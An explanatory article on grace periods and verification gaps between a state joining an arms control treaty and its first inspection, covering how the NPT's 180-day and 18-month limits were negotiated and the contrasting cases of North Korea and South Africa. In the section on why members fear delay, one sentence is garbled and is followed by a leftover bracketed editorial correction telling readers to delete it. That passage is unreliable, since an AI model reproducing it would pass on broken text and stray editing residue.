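# Deadlines for starting inspections after a state joins an arms control treaty

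## What happens between joining a treaty and the first inspection

Many treaties that limit or ban a kind of weapon let inspectors check on site whether members are complying. Inspections seldom begin on the day a state joins, because the state must first finish its own legal procedures, tell the other members what it holds and, under some treaties, negotiate a further agreement on how the inspectors will work. Most of these steps have deadlines. The grace period is the time a treaty allows between a state's joining and a given verification duty. The verification gap is the time that actually passes before the first inspection, which may be much longer or shorter than the treaty's drafters intended. Since 2023, the drafters of proposed agreements on artificial intelligence have faced the same choice of timetable.

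*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply. Two international bodies do much of this work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear activities to check that states do not turn them to weapons. Most of its inspection work now comes from a later treaty, the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies a single treaty, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). It has a permanent technical staff, an executive council and a conference of all member states.

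### From signature to routine inspection

A government usually begins by signing the treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, signing a multilateral treaty does not normally make a state a party to it. The state has announced that it intends to join, and until it does, it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is limited and does not require the state to accept inspections.

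A signatory accepts a treaty as binding by ratifying it. Between signature and ratification, the government can seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. This interval generally has no time limit, so a state that wants a long preparation can ratify late, whatever the treaty's own deadlines are. A state that never signed may accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes only one step. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties later agree to it.

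Even after parliament votes to join a treaty, the government must deposit a formal document with the treaty's depositary, the official or government that receives such documents and notifies the other states. The document must be signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, or by someone with their authority. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 550 treaties, while the British, American and Soviet governments took on the role for the NPT. The recorded date of deposit is usually the date the state joins.

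A treaty becomes legally binding when it enters into force. For its first parties, this happens once enough states, or particular required states, have deposited their documents. A state that joins later has its own date of entry into force. Under the NPT, that date is the day of deposit. Other treaties add a waiting period. For example, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, though not an arms control treaty, takes effect for a later party on the first day of the month after the sixtieth day following deposit. A state that deposits on 10 January reaches its sixtieth day in March and becomes a party on 1 April.

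Some treaties allow provisional application, in which a state follows the treaty's rules before the treaty is legally in force for it, usually because its domestic procedures are unfinished. If those rules include the ones on inspections, inspectors can start work sooner. But the state can stop whenever it likes, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A full party has to follow the treaty's withdrawal rules, which in the NPT require three months' notice and a statement of reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

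Under some treaties, the next step is an inspection agreement. For an NPT member without nuclear weapons, this is a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. "Safeguards" is the IAEA's word for its inspections and the accounting checks that go with them. A second document, the subsidiary arrangements, specifies how the procedures will work in practice and includes an attachment for each facility.

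The state then makes its initial declaration of what it holds. The IAEA calls this the initial report and uses it to set up a single inventory of the state's nuclear material, which it updates from later reports and inspections (*Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). Practice elsewhere varies. UNIDIR notes that under some treaties states must provide the first figures before entry into force, and that some treaties have the other parties accept those figures automatically, while others allow them to negotiate over the figures or check them at once.

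During the baseline inspection, inspectors visit the declared places and compare what they find with the state's declaration. The IAEA does this through ad hoc inspections. Until the subsidiary arrangements have named "strategic points" in each facility, inspectors may go to any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. On the routine inspections that follow, they may go only to the strategic points. A state that wants to limit access therefore has a reason to complete the subsidiary arrangements.

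Routine inspections are much more predictable. The IAEA ordinarily gives at least 24 hours' notice for facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though it may make some visits unannounced. Sites with the smallest holdings receive at most one routine inspection a year. The IAEA also proposes each inspector by name and can designate that person for the country only if the government agrees. Many treaties give the inspected state a similar right to object to inspectors, usually with a time limit so that it cannot use objections to delay inspections.

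### The parts of a deadline

A treaty deadline has three parts: the event that starts the clock, the length of time, and the duty that must be done by the end of it. Under the NPT, a state's agreement with the IAEA must enter into force within 18 months of the start of negotiations. Under the CWC, a state must deliver its declarations within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for that state. The two periods cover different steps and neither ends in an inspection, so comparing their lengths doesn't show which treaty's inspectors arrive sooner.

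Two "30-day" deadlines for the same kind of duty can give states different amounts of time. A state's initial report to the IAEA is due within 30 days of the last day of the calendar month in which its safeguards agreement enters into force. A state whose agreement takes effect on 31 March has 30 days to report, while one whose agreement takes effect on 2 March has 59, because both reports are due on 30 April.

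It also matters who controls the starting event. A joining state chooses its own date of deposit, but not the date on which a treaty first enters into force, which may depend on dozens of other governments. The start of a negotiation involves two sides, who can disagree about whether an exchange of letters counts. Control over the final duty matters too. A state can submit a declaration by itself, so it is clearly at fault if the declaration is late. An agreement needs the consent of both sides, and each can blame the other for a delay. An inspection also depends on the agency having the staff and equipment to carry it out.

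Deadlines can also run one after another, so periods that each look reasonable can add up to a long delay. Suppose a treaty gives a new member twelve months to conclude an inspection agreement and one more month to declare its holdings, then gives inspectors three months to make their first visit. The first inspection could come sixteen months after the state joins, even if everyone meets their deadlines. If the inspection agreement is a year late, the later steps are delayed too.

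### Separate agreements and built-in rules

These differences come from two treaty designs. Some treaties, such as the NPT, oblige each member to accept inspections but leave the terms to a separate agreement between that member and an inspecting agency. Others, such as the CWC, contain their own inspection rules, which a state accepts by joining. The CWC's Verification Annex sets out in detail what a member must declare and how inspectors will check it.

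The separate agreement lets negotiators finish the main treaty without settling every technical question. It also lets the agency fit the details to each country, which is useful because some members have a large nuclear industry and others have almost no nuclear material. UNIDIR's handbook notes that the parties sometimes put off the details of verification because time runs short at the end of the talks. It says this may make a treaty easier to agree, but may also jeopardise the treaty's implementation.

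Negotiating a separate agreement with each new member delays inspections. The treaty may bind the state throughout the negotiation, while the agency has no agreed right to inspect. The IAEA has shortened the process by negotiating from a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), but each state must still agree to the text before it has force. Even an agreement in force does not guarantee an early inspection. For states with very little nuclear material, the IAEA has long used an additional document, the small quantities protocol, which in its original form suspended most of the procedures, including the initial report and inspections.

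When inspection rules are built into the treaty, the states drafting it negotiate access, notice and secrecy once, and states that join later accept the result unchanged. The deadline for starting inspections can then run from the treaty's entry into force for each state, with no second signature needed. However, the initial negotiation is longer and harder. Governments that find the rules too intrusive or too expensive may never join, and rules written for everyone suit some members badly. This design still has a clear advantage in speed, because it gives a reluctant member one fewer opportunity to delay.

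### Why new members want time

Much of the work of joining a treaty is tedious and takes months, even for a government acting in good faith. The government may need to pass new laws before it can require private companies to report their stocks or admit foreign inspectors. The United Nations Secretary-General has said that many countries lack the expertise and resources to participate fully in treaties, "especially when national legislation is needed".

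A state may also have to gather a lot of information about its weapons, past and present. *Article III* in the OPCW's text of the CWC requires a member to give the precise location, total quantity and detailed inventory of any chemical weapons it has. The member must also declare any transfers of such weapons since 1 January 1946, any production facility it has had since that date, and any laboratory or test site built or used primarily to develop them. It must also list the chemicals it keeps for riot control. A defence ministry with poor archives could spend a long time working out what it shipped abroad in 1950, and a hurried answer may well contain honest mistakes.

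Protecting secrets also takes time. Inspectors will see more than they came to inspect, which worries both armies and companies. UNIDIR describes the usual remedy, managed access, under which the host may cover equipment or switch off certain computers while the inspectors are in the room. Somebody has to decide beforehand what to cover, and staff have to learn how to escort a team without obstructing it or revealing more than they must. Trial inspections help, but they also take time. Companies also worry about bad publicity, trade secrets and the cost of the disruption. UNIDIR reported in 2003 that the chemical industry's initial fears had not come true. That is some reason to discount such fears when a government uses them to justify a long delay, though the industry had also had time to prepare.

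### Why other members fear delay

While a state is counting its weapons, it could also hide them at a site it does not plan to declare, or clean up a laboratory. It could also finish forbidden work that was nearly complete when it joined, and hide the product before inspections begin. UNIDIR notes that inspections of suspected sites should in theory come at short notice, so that the host cannot remove or hide the evidence. A grace period of many months gives a dishonest state far more warning than that.

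A false initial declaration does lasting damage because inspectors measure later changes against it. If a state leaves out a tenth of its stock, every later report can balance and the missing tenth will never show up in the accounts. Delay also weakens deterrence, because a state tempted to cheat normally has to worry that it could be caught at any time, and it has much less to worry about until the first inspection is possible.

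Until the first inspection, some members can monitor the new member with their own satellites and intelligence services, known as national technical means, which need no inspection agreement. But these capabilities vary widely among members. According to UNIDIR, they remain the main source of verification information for the United States, while most states learn far more from international inspections than they could find out alone. A long delay before the first inspection therefore most affects the members least able to monitor for themselves.

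Both sides of this argument seem right to me-too degree only if one treats the grace period as a single block.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph just above is garbled and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

The two concerns conflict less if a treaty sets more than one deadline within the grace period. A state may need months to trace old shipments but only days to list the depots it uses now, so the depot list can be due early and the shipment records later.

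### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors check a state's declaration for correctness (whether what it declared is true) and completeness (whether it declared everything it should have).

Suppose a state declares one depot with 100 chemical shells. If inspectors count 100 shells of the declared type there, the declaration is correct. It would be incorrect if they found only 90. If the state also has 40 shells in a barn elsewhere in the country, the declaration is still correct but incomplete.

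An agency can estimate fairly well how many people and weeks it needs to check that a state's declaration is correct, because inspectors work through a list the state has given them. It is harder to set a deadline for checking that the declaration is complete, because inspectors have to search for unlisted items without being told where to look. They need other tools for this, such as satellite images, trade records, environmental samples and, under some treaties, challenge inspections, which another member can request at a suspected site whether or not the state has declared it.

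Under its comprehensive agreements, the IAEA looks for diversion of declared material and for undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. A treaty can sensibly set a date for the first count of declared items. It is much harder to see what a deadline for establishing that the declaration is complete would mean, since inspectors who have found nothing by then may only have looked in the wrong places. The IAEA acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible, and it reviews its conclusions about each state every year.

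## 1967–1972: how the NPT set 180 days and 18 months

The two time limits in the NPT's safeguards article come from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature on 14 February 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. Article 13, in the IAEA's text of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*, requires each party to negotiate an agreement placing its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. The party must begin negotiations within 180 days of depositing its ratification, and the agreement must enter into force within 18 months of the start of negotiations. The second limit has an exception for "unforeseen circumstances or force majeure", meaning events outside the state's control. Because the first period starts when each party deposits its own ratification, a state that joins decades late still has about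 two years to bring its agreement into force.

### The blank article

The first American draft of the NPT, in August 1965, set no time limits for safeguards because it barely required them. Parties would only have had to cooperate in facilitating "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards", according to *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) by George Bunn, who negotiated the article for the United States.

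The word "equivalent" left room for Euratom, the nuclear agency of the six Common Market countries, which had its own inspectors. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in all of those countries except France, which it accepted as a nuclear-weapon state. West Germany and Italy objected, partly because some IAEA inspectors might be Soviet nationals. They also worried about France, and an Italian official told the Americans that it might escape safeguards altogether and draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. There was also a legal difficulty, because Euratom owned the fissionable material that its members used for peaceful purposes. The Americans argued that the Soviet Union could not get that material under IAEA safeguards without an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.

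By the summer of 1967 the two superpowers had settled most of the treaty. They submitted identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva on 24 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2025). Article III, on safeguards, was blank. (Bunn remembers the draft without an inspection article as dating from 1966, but American officials were still worrying about a blank Article III in October 1967.)

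### Where the figures came from

An internal American history of the talks, declassified by the U.S. Department of State (2018), describes how negotiators filled the blank. The American draft of the article gave states a three-year transition period. In late August the Soviet delegates replied that this was too long because their instructions allowed only a year and a half. On 1 September the Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise text that gave states 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to open negotiations with the IAEA, and 18 months from the start of those negotiations to bring an agreement into force. American officials added the two periods and called the result a two-year transition.

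Bunn gives a different account of who wrote this text. He says he wrote the first draft, using the safeguards language of the Latin American treaty among other sources, and that two Soviet colleagues then revised it. Because neither delegation had authority to depart from its instructions, the Americans reported the result to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets agreed to report it to Moscow as an American one. If he is right, the official history credits Roshchin with the compromise because it relies on cables written to give that impression.

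The two accounts do agree on the Latin American model. On 22 September Roshchin told the Americans that he had taken the two-year period from the Tlatelolco treaty, that it therefore had some international standing, and that he would object to lengthening it. Precedent and the delegates' instructions seem to explain the figures better than any estimate of how long a safeguards negotiation takes. Nobody had yet negotiated an agreement of the kind the NPT would require, so there was little experience to base an estimate on. The split into two periods may also have helped, because the Soviets could point to 18 months, as their instructions required, and the Americans to two years.

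### Euratom's members and the "guillotine"

The Americans then had to persuade their allies. At a meeting of NATO's council on 13 September, Italy's ambassador complained that the Soviet text allowed only two years, not the five Italy had suggested. He also thought it contained a "guillotine", the negotiators' word for an automatic cut-off, because IAEA safeguards would apply if Euratom and the IAEA had not reached an agreement by the deadline.

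The allies disagreed about whether there was a "guillotine" time limit. William Foster, who led the American delegation, said there was not. The British concluded that the earlier American draft had one but the Soviet text did not. The West Germans cared less about the time limit than about the obligation to accept IAEA safeguards, which the text imposed whatever the timetable.

Washington reassured the allies that they would have more time than the text suggested. The two years would begin only when the treaty entered into force, which the Americans expected to take about a year and a half, and Euratom could start exploratory talks with the IAEA at once, so it would have more than three years in all. (The treaty did not enter into force until March 1970, so the outer limit fell four and a half years after Roshchin's offer.) The Americans also told the allies in a memorandum of 5 October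 that IAEA safeguards could not apply in Euratom countries until the two organisations had reached an agreement. Euratom's members could also hold back their ratifications if the negotiations went badly. Foster had seen this from the start and counted it among the text's merits.

These assurances did not satisfy everyone. West Germany proposed deleting all the time periods, but by 28 October its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, had said it would accept them. On 24 October the foreign ministers of Euratom's five non-nuclear members agreed on five principles, the last of which ruled out a guillotine. Their experts then made the broader point that nothing in Article III should weaken Euratom's position in its negotiations with the IAEA, "as for example on a time period".

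On 2 November the Americans gave Roshchin a revised article that left both time limits unchanged. On 18 November the Soviet Union accepted all of it except the first sentence, where it wanted a clearer commitment to a single IAEA system. In mid-January 1968, with the text nearly settled, Roshchin tried once more to get a cut-off. He asked the American negotiator Adrian Fisher to comment on a statement that Euratom's members would conclude their agreement within two years and that IAEA control would apply after that. Fisher replied that Euratom's own system would continue and that suggesting otherwise now would be a drastic change. On 18 January the two governments submitted a complete draft treaty without such a statement.

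The negotiators discussed an automatic cut-off for months, Euratom's members rejected it in writing, and the Soviets failed to get even a statement that one existed. This history makes it hard to argue that the treaty gives the IAEA a right to inspect on the day the 18 months run out.

### What Article III.4 requires

The final text has four sentences. The first, in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, requires non-nuclear-weapon parties to conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", a phrase that let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the treaty naming Euratom. The other three set the timetable:

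- Negotiations "shall commence within 180 days from the original entry into force" of the treaty.
- A state that deposits its ratification or accession after those 180 days must begin negotiations "not later than the date of such deposit".
- The agreement must take effect no more than eighteen months after "the date of initiation of negotiations".

The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970 with 46 parties, three of them nuclear-weapon states. The other 43 had until 1 September 1970 to open negotiations. A state that began on the last day had until 1 March 1972 to bring its agreement into force.

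The 180 days ran from the same date for every state, so a state that joined during that period had less time to open negotiations. One that deposited on 1 August 1970 had 31 days left. From 2 September 1970 onwards, a new party had to have opened negotiations by the day it joined. That leaves at most 18 months from deposit, and possibly less, because the 18 months run from the opening of negotiations, even if that came before the deposit. Read literally, the rule gives a state that opens talks a year before joining only six months after it joins, instead of the 18 it would have had by waiting until the day of deposit. Shortening the time for states that prepare early can hardly have been the intention.

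The NPT is stricter than its model, the Tlatelolco treaty, in two ways. First, it sets an earlier deadline. A state that deposits on 1 January 1980 has until 1 July 1981 to finish negotiations under the NPT. Under the Tlatelolco treaty, it can wait until 29 June 1980 to open negotiations and has until 29 December 1981 to finish. Second, the NPT omits the Tlatelolco treaty's exception for unforeseen circumstances, which may excuse a state whose parliament is dissolved or whose negotiations stall through no fault of its own. Later nuclear treaties still copied the 180-day and 18-month limits.

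### The periods inside the safeguards agreement

When the deadline for opening negotiations passed in September 1970, a committee at the IAEA was still working on the standard text for the agreements, which was not agreed until April 1971, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2019). By then, a state that had opened negotiations on the last permitted day had used about seven of its 18 months.

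Euratom's members were under no such pressure. They had signed the NPT but, as Bunn explains, put off ratifying it until the IAEA had worked out standards they could accept. The IAEA needed them to join eventually, so their threat to stay out gave them leverage over the text. The deadlines put the most pressure on the states that had joined promptly.

The standard text, IAEA document INFCIRC/153, appears in full in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). An agreement on this model enters into force when the IAEA receives written notice that the state has met its legal and constitutional requirements. The NPT's 18 months therefore have to cover ratification at home as well as negotiation in Vienna. A signed agreement that still needs parliament's approval does not meet the deadline.

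Several shorter periods begin when the agreement enters into force:

- The state must send its initial report within 30 days of the end of that calendar month.
- The state and the IAEA must make every effort to bring the subsidiary arrangements into force within 90 days. A later date needs the consent of both.
- The two sides should, if possible, complete the approval of inspectors for the first visits within 30 days. If that looks impossible, the IAEA designates inspectors temporarily.
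- The IAEA must give at least a week's notice of an ad hoc inspection to check the initial report.

The third of these is well designed, because without the temporary designations a state could delay the first visit by objecting to one inspector after another. A team should therefore be ready before the initial report arrives. The 90-day deadline is less strict, since it requires only "every effort" to meet it. But missing it does not keep inspectors out, because the IAEA may apply its procedures to the material in the state's inventory as soon as the agreement is in force.

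These periods set deadlines for the state's duties but not for the IAEA's first inspection. INFCIRC/153 says that the IAEA "may make" ad hoc inspections but sets no date by which it must.

### The longest lawful wait

There is therefore no legal limit on the wait before the first inspection, since the IAEA could take its time. The table shows how long a state could hold inspectors off while meeting every deadline. It assumes that the state uses all the time allowed and that the IAEA waits for the initial report before giving a week's notice.

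| Step | Original party | State depositing on 1 January 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| NPT binds the state | 5 March 1970 | 1 January 1980 |
| Last day to open negotiations | 1 September 1970 | 1 January 1980 |
| Last day for the agreement to enter into force | 1 March 1972 | 1 July 1981 |
| Last day to send the initial report | 30 April 1972 | 30 August 1981 |
| First ad hoc inspection | 7 May 1972 | 6 September 1981 |
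| Total wait | About 26 months | About 20 months |

Inspectors might arrive somewhat sooner, before the initial report. The state has to give the IAEA design information about its existing facilities while they discuss the subsidiary arrangements, and the IAEA may send inspectors to check it, also at a week's notice. Such a visit would show whether a plant matched its drawings, but not how much nuclear material the country had. Routine inspections would normally start later than the dates in the table. For the original party, the 90 days for the subsidiary arrangements ended on 30 May 1972.

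The legal negotiation takes up most of the wait. In the 1980 example, the agreement enters into force after 18 of the 20 months, leaving two months for everything the state and the inspectors must do afterward. Halving the time allowed for the initial report would have saved at most a month.

### What the article leaves out

Article III.4 does not define when negotiations begin, which could be with a first letter to the IAEA or at a first meeting months later. The choice determines both whether the state began on time and when the 18 months end. A state that never begins has clearly broken the duty to open negotiations, but the 18 months run from an event that has not happened. The sensible reading, which the article does not state, is that they run from the last day on which the state could lawfully have begun.

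The article also sets no penalty for lateness. The IAEA's governing board can demand urgent action from a state, or report that it cannot verify the state's nuclear material, but in INFCIRC/153 these powers are terms of the safeguards agreement, which a state without an agreement has not accepted. The article puts the whole duty on the state, since the IAEA is not a party to the NPT.

The nearest thing to a sanction is Article III.2, which forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for handling it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the safeguards required by the treaty will cover the material. A country that depends on imported fuel therefore has a good reason to conclude its safeguards agreement. Euratom's members saw this at once, and in November 1967 Belgium asked the United States for a specific assurance that supplies would continue if the negotiations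 with the IAEA failed. According to the U.S. Department of State history, Washington had told its allies that the ban would take effect only some time after the treaty entered into force, which left enough time to reach an agreement, and that it did not contemplate failure. The American embassy in Brussels recommended promising not to penalise any state that negotiated in good faith, but Washington did not change its position.

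That pressure works only on importers, and only if exporters apply the rule. A state with its own uranium and plants could ignore it. Many agreements came late, including Euratom's.

The article also provides for no inspections in the meantime, though in practice some countries were already partly inspected. The IAEA had agreements covering particular reactors and shipments of material, and the United States had secured the right to inspect research reactors that it supplied. INFCIRC/153 provides for suspending the older IAEA safeguards once the new agreement takes effect. But these earlier arrangements covered only what they listed, so a plant that a country had built itself, with its own material, could be outside all of them.

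The NPT's drafters took the time limits from their Latin American model, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, but left out its special inspections. Under Article 16 of the original Tlatelolco text, any party that suspected another of a forbidden activity could ask the treaty's council for a special inspection, which the council had to arrange immediately. The inspectors were to have "full and free access" to the places and information they needed. The right to request an inspection did not depend on whether the suspected state had concluded its agreement with the IAEA. Although the parties still had to draw up the procedures and the accuser would normally pay, the provision offered a way to inspect a new member that was still negotiating its agreement.

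### Eighteen months and the IAEA's detection goals

INFCIRC/153 gives the purpose of safeguards as "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, without saying what counts as timely. The IAEA later put figures on it, which its *Safeguards Glossary* sets out. They depend on how quickly a state could turn each kind of material into a weapon:

- **One month** for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, which is nearly ready for use in a bomb.
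- **Three months** for irradiated direct-use material, such as the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, which a state must first extract chemically.
- **One year** for indirect-use material, such as natural or low-enriched uranium, which needs enrichment or time in a reactor first.

The 18-month limit is eighteen times the IAEA's detection goal for separated plutonium, six times its goal for spent fuel and one and a half times its goal for ordinary reactor fuel. A state that joined with a stock of separated plutonium could lawfully go uninspected for 20 months, but after that the IAEA would aim to detect a diversion from the stock within one month.

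The detection goals cover the time from a diversion to its discovery, and they apply to material already in the IAEA's accounts. The 18 months are the time allowed for concluding a legal agreement, and most states that join have no intention of diverting anything. But diversion in this early period is also harder to detect, because material that a state hides before its initial report never enters the accounts that inspectors check for losses.

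The article also gives every state the same 18 months, whether it has a plutonium plant or no reactor at all. A timetable graded by material, like the later goals, would have sent inspectors first to where the danger was greatest. But it would have been very hard to negotiate in 1967, because Western Europe already had plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and Euratom's members were the ones asking for more time.

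## 1972–2026: what states did with the 18 months

Most of the NPT's 43 original non-nuclear parties missed the first deadline, which fell on 1 March 1972 at the latest. Some governments do seem to have hurried to meet it. Finland's safeguards agreement, the first under the treaty, took effect on 9 February, Canada's on 21 February, and Denmark's and Norway's on 1 March. Afghanistan, another original party, had no agreement in force until 20 February 1978, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021).

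Euratom's five non-nuclear members delayed their ratifications, as the Americans had suggested they could. They signed an agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, deposited their ratifications together on 2 May 1975, and brought the agreement into force on 21 February 1977. If the 18 months ran from deposit, they ended on 2 November 1976 and Euratom was 16 weeks late. If they ran from the opening of negotiations, as Article III.4 literally provides, they had ended before the five countries joined. Nobody treated either breach as important. Euratom's own inspectors worked throughout, so the plants were still inspected during the delay, though not by the IAEA under the NPT.

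### How late the others were

States that joined later often missed the deadline by much longer. Andorra and Angola both joined in 1996, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies dates their agreements to 2010, at least twelve years past the limit. Algeria, which had nuclear reactors, joined in January 1995 and was only about six months late. Timor-Leste joined in 2003 and had no agreement in force until 2024, when it brought two into force on the same day, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

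At the end of 2024, only three parties were still late, and the IAEA could draw no safeguards conclusion for them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor names them as Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. In June 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing their agreements into force that year. Somalia's agreement came about 54 years late, as it had been a party since the treaty's first day. Only Equatorial Guinea now appears to be without an agreement. It joined in 1984 and should have had one by 1986.

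### North Korea joins without an agreement

North Korea already had some facilities under inspection when it joined the treaty. In 1977 it had accepted IAEA safeguards on a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a critical assembly, a device for studying chain reactions at very low power. This was the older kind of agreement, which *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes as tied to particular facilities and items.

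In 1979 North Korea began building a second reactor, of its own design, at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. It ran on natural uranium, which the country could mine, and had an electrical output of 5 megawatts. IAEA inspectors could check the old research reactor in the same complex but had no right to look at the new one.

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union required this before it would supply nuclear power stations, which never arrived. Its 18 months ended on 12 June 1987. The IAEA wasted much of that time by first sending a draft for the wrong type of agreement, one that covers individual facilities. When it sent the right draft in 1987, it allowed another 18 months, until December 1988.

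That date passed too, and North Korea took no action except to set political conditions for concluding the agreement, according to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997). The new reactor had started up in 1986. Around 1987, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), work began on a "Radiochemical Laboratory", a plant for reprocessing (chemically extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel).

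The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, four years and ten months after the treaty's deadline and more than three years after the extended one. North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May, 26 days before it was due, and inspections began the same month, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Hans Blix, the director general, told the Security Council that the inspectors' visits began in June; he had toured the sites himself in May. The verification gap lasted about six years and five months, all but a few weeks of it because no agreement was in force.

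### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea's initial report included far more than the IAEA had officially known about. Besides the research reactor, it listed the 5-megawatt reactor, a fuel fabrication plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory and two much larger reactors under construction. Fischer estimates that one of these two, due for completion in 1995, could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

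North Korea also showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in 1990, during the laboratory's only reprocessing run.

The IAEA could test that account. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and the plutonium from a single reprocessing run should match the liquid waste left over from it. Inspectors sampled both, and by July 1992 the results disagreed with the declaration and with each other. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that the inspectors had not seen. In an April 1993 briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Blix told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match". The analyses suggested several reprocessing runs, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium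 amounted to grams or kilograms.

The IAEA therefore looked for the waste. Blix estimated that there were about 200 cubic metres of it for every kilogram of plutonium, which made it much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. Satellite pictures from the United States showed two likely waste stores at Yongbyon, neither of which was in the initial report. IAEA officials had briefly visited one on 14 September 1992 and seen a one-storey building containing some military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed another storey underneath. The other site was covered with earth and planted with trees in the autumn of 1992, and its road was erased, while inspections were under way elsewhere in the complex.

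North Korea refused access, saying both sites were military. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which can go beyond the places open to ordinary inspectors. The IAEA had never asked for one at an undeclared site. On 25 February its Board of Governors backed him and asked for a report within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council.

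The fuel inside the 5-megawatt reactor was the remaining source of evidence. It could have shown whether North Korea was still using the original load from 1986, as it claimed, or had replaced it. If North Korea had replaced it, the original fuel may have gone to the reprocessing plant. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel so hastily that the IAEA could no longer work out the history of the core.

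An agreement with the United States that October froze the plants under IAEA monitoring. It postponed full inspection until construction of two new power reactors, to be supplied by an American-led consortium, was well advanced. Fischer reports that observers expected this to take another five to seven years. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that checking the 1992 declaration would take three to four years, but North Korea refused to discuss the work. North Korea ordered the inspectors out in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month. The IAEA never verified the declaration.

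### What earlier inspections could have caught

If North Korea's agreement had taken effect on the last day the treaty allowed, 12 June 1987, its initial report would have been due on 30 July, and inspectors could have arrived in early August. By then, the reactor would have been running for about a year, and the reprocessing plant would have been under construction.

That would have made the later dispute much easier to settle. Inspectors could have put cameras and seals on the reactor and recorded every refuelling, leaving little doubt about whether it still held its first core. They could also have learned the reprocessing plant's layout before it handled any fuel, and measured what went in and came out in 1990. Instead, they arrived afterwards and had to reconstruct what had happened from samples and from records that North Korea controlled.

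It is less clear that inspectors in 1987 would have found anything North Korea chose to leave out of its declaration. The IAEA's methods were weaker then, and Blix credited the 1992 findings partly to improved techniques and partly to information from other governments. Iraq had been under a comprehensive agreement since 1972, but the Arms Control Association notes that its secret weapons programme went undetected until after the 1991 Gulf War despite IAEA inspections. North Korea would have had difficulty omitting a 5-megawatt reactor, but it might have been able to omit a small reprocessing experiment.

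Prompt inspection would not have stopped North Korea from making plutonium either. The NPT lets a non-nuclear state reprocess fuel if it declares the material and accepts safeguards on it. North Korea could have built up a lawful, fully inspected stock and then left the treaty on three months' notice. But the other parties would have known how much plutonium it had. The harm from the delay that can be shown with some confidence is the loss of a reliable starting figure, which no later inspection could replace.

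### South Africa's 68 days

South Africa acceded to the NPT on 10 July 1991. Its safeguards agreement was signed and entered into force on 16 September, 68 days later and almost 16 months before the 18-month deadline. South Africa sent its initial report on 30 October, the last permitted day, and ad hoc inspections began in November, about four months after accession.

| | North Korea | South Africa |
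|---|---|---|
| Accession | 12 December 1985 | 10 July 1991 |
| End of the 18 months | 12 June 1987 | 10 January 1993 |
| Agreement in force | 10 April 1992 | 16 September 1991 |
| Initial report | 4 May 1992 | 30 October 1991 |
| First ad hoc inspections | May 1992 | November 1991 |
| Verification gap | About 77 months | About 4 months |

South Africa's Koeberg power station, its SAFARI research reactor and a complex for handling radioactive material had been under the older safeguards since their construction. But the country also had two enrichment plants outside all safeguards, and one of them had made highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. In September 1991 the IAEA General Conference (1991) asked the director general to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete.

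The IAEA Director General appointed a team of senior safeguards staff. Ordinary inspectors measured the declared material to check South Africa's figures. The team had to find out whether the country had ever made more than it declared, which meant reconstructing about fifteen years of production.

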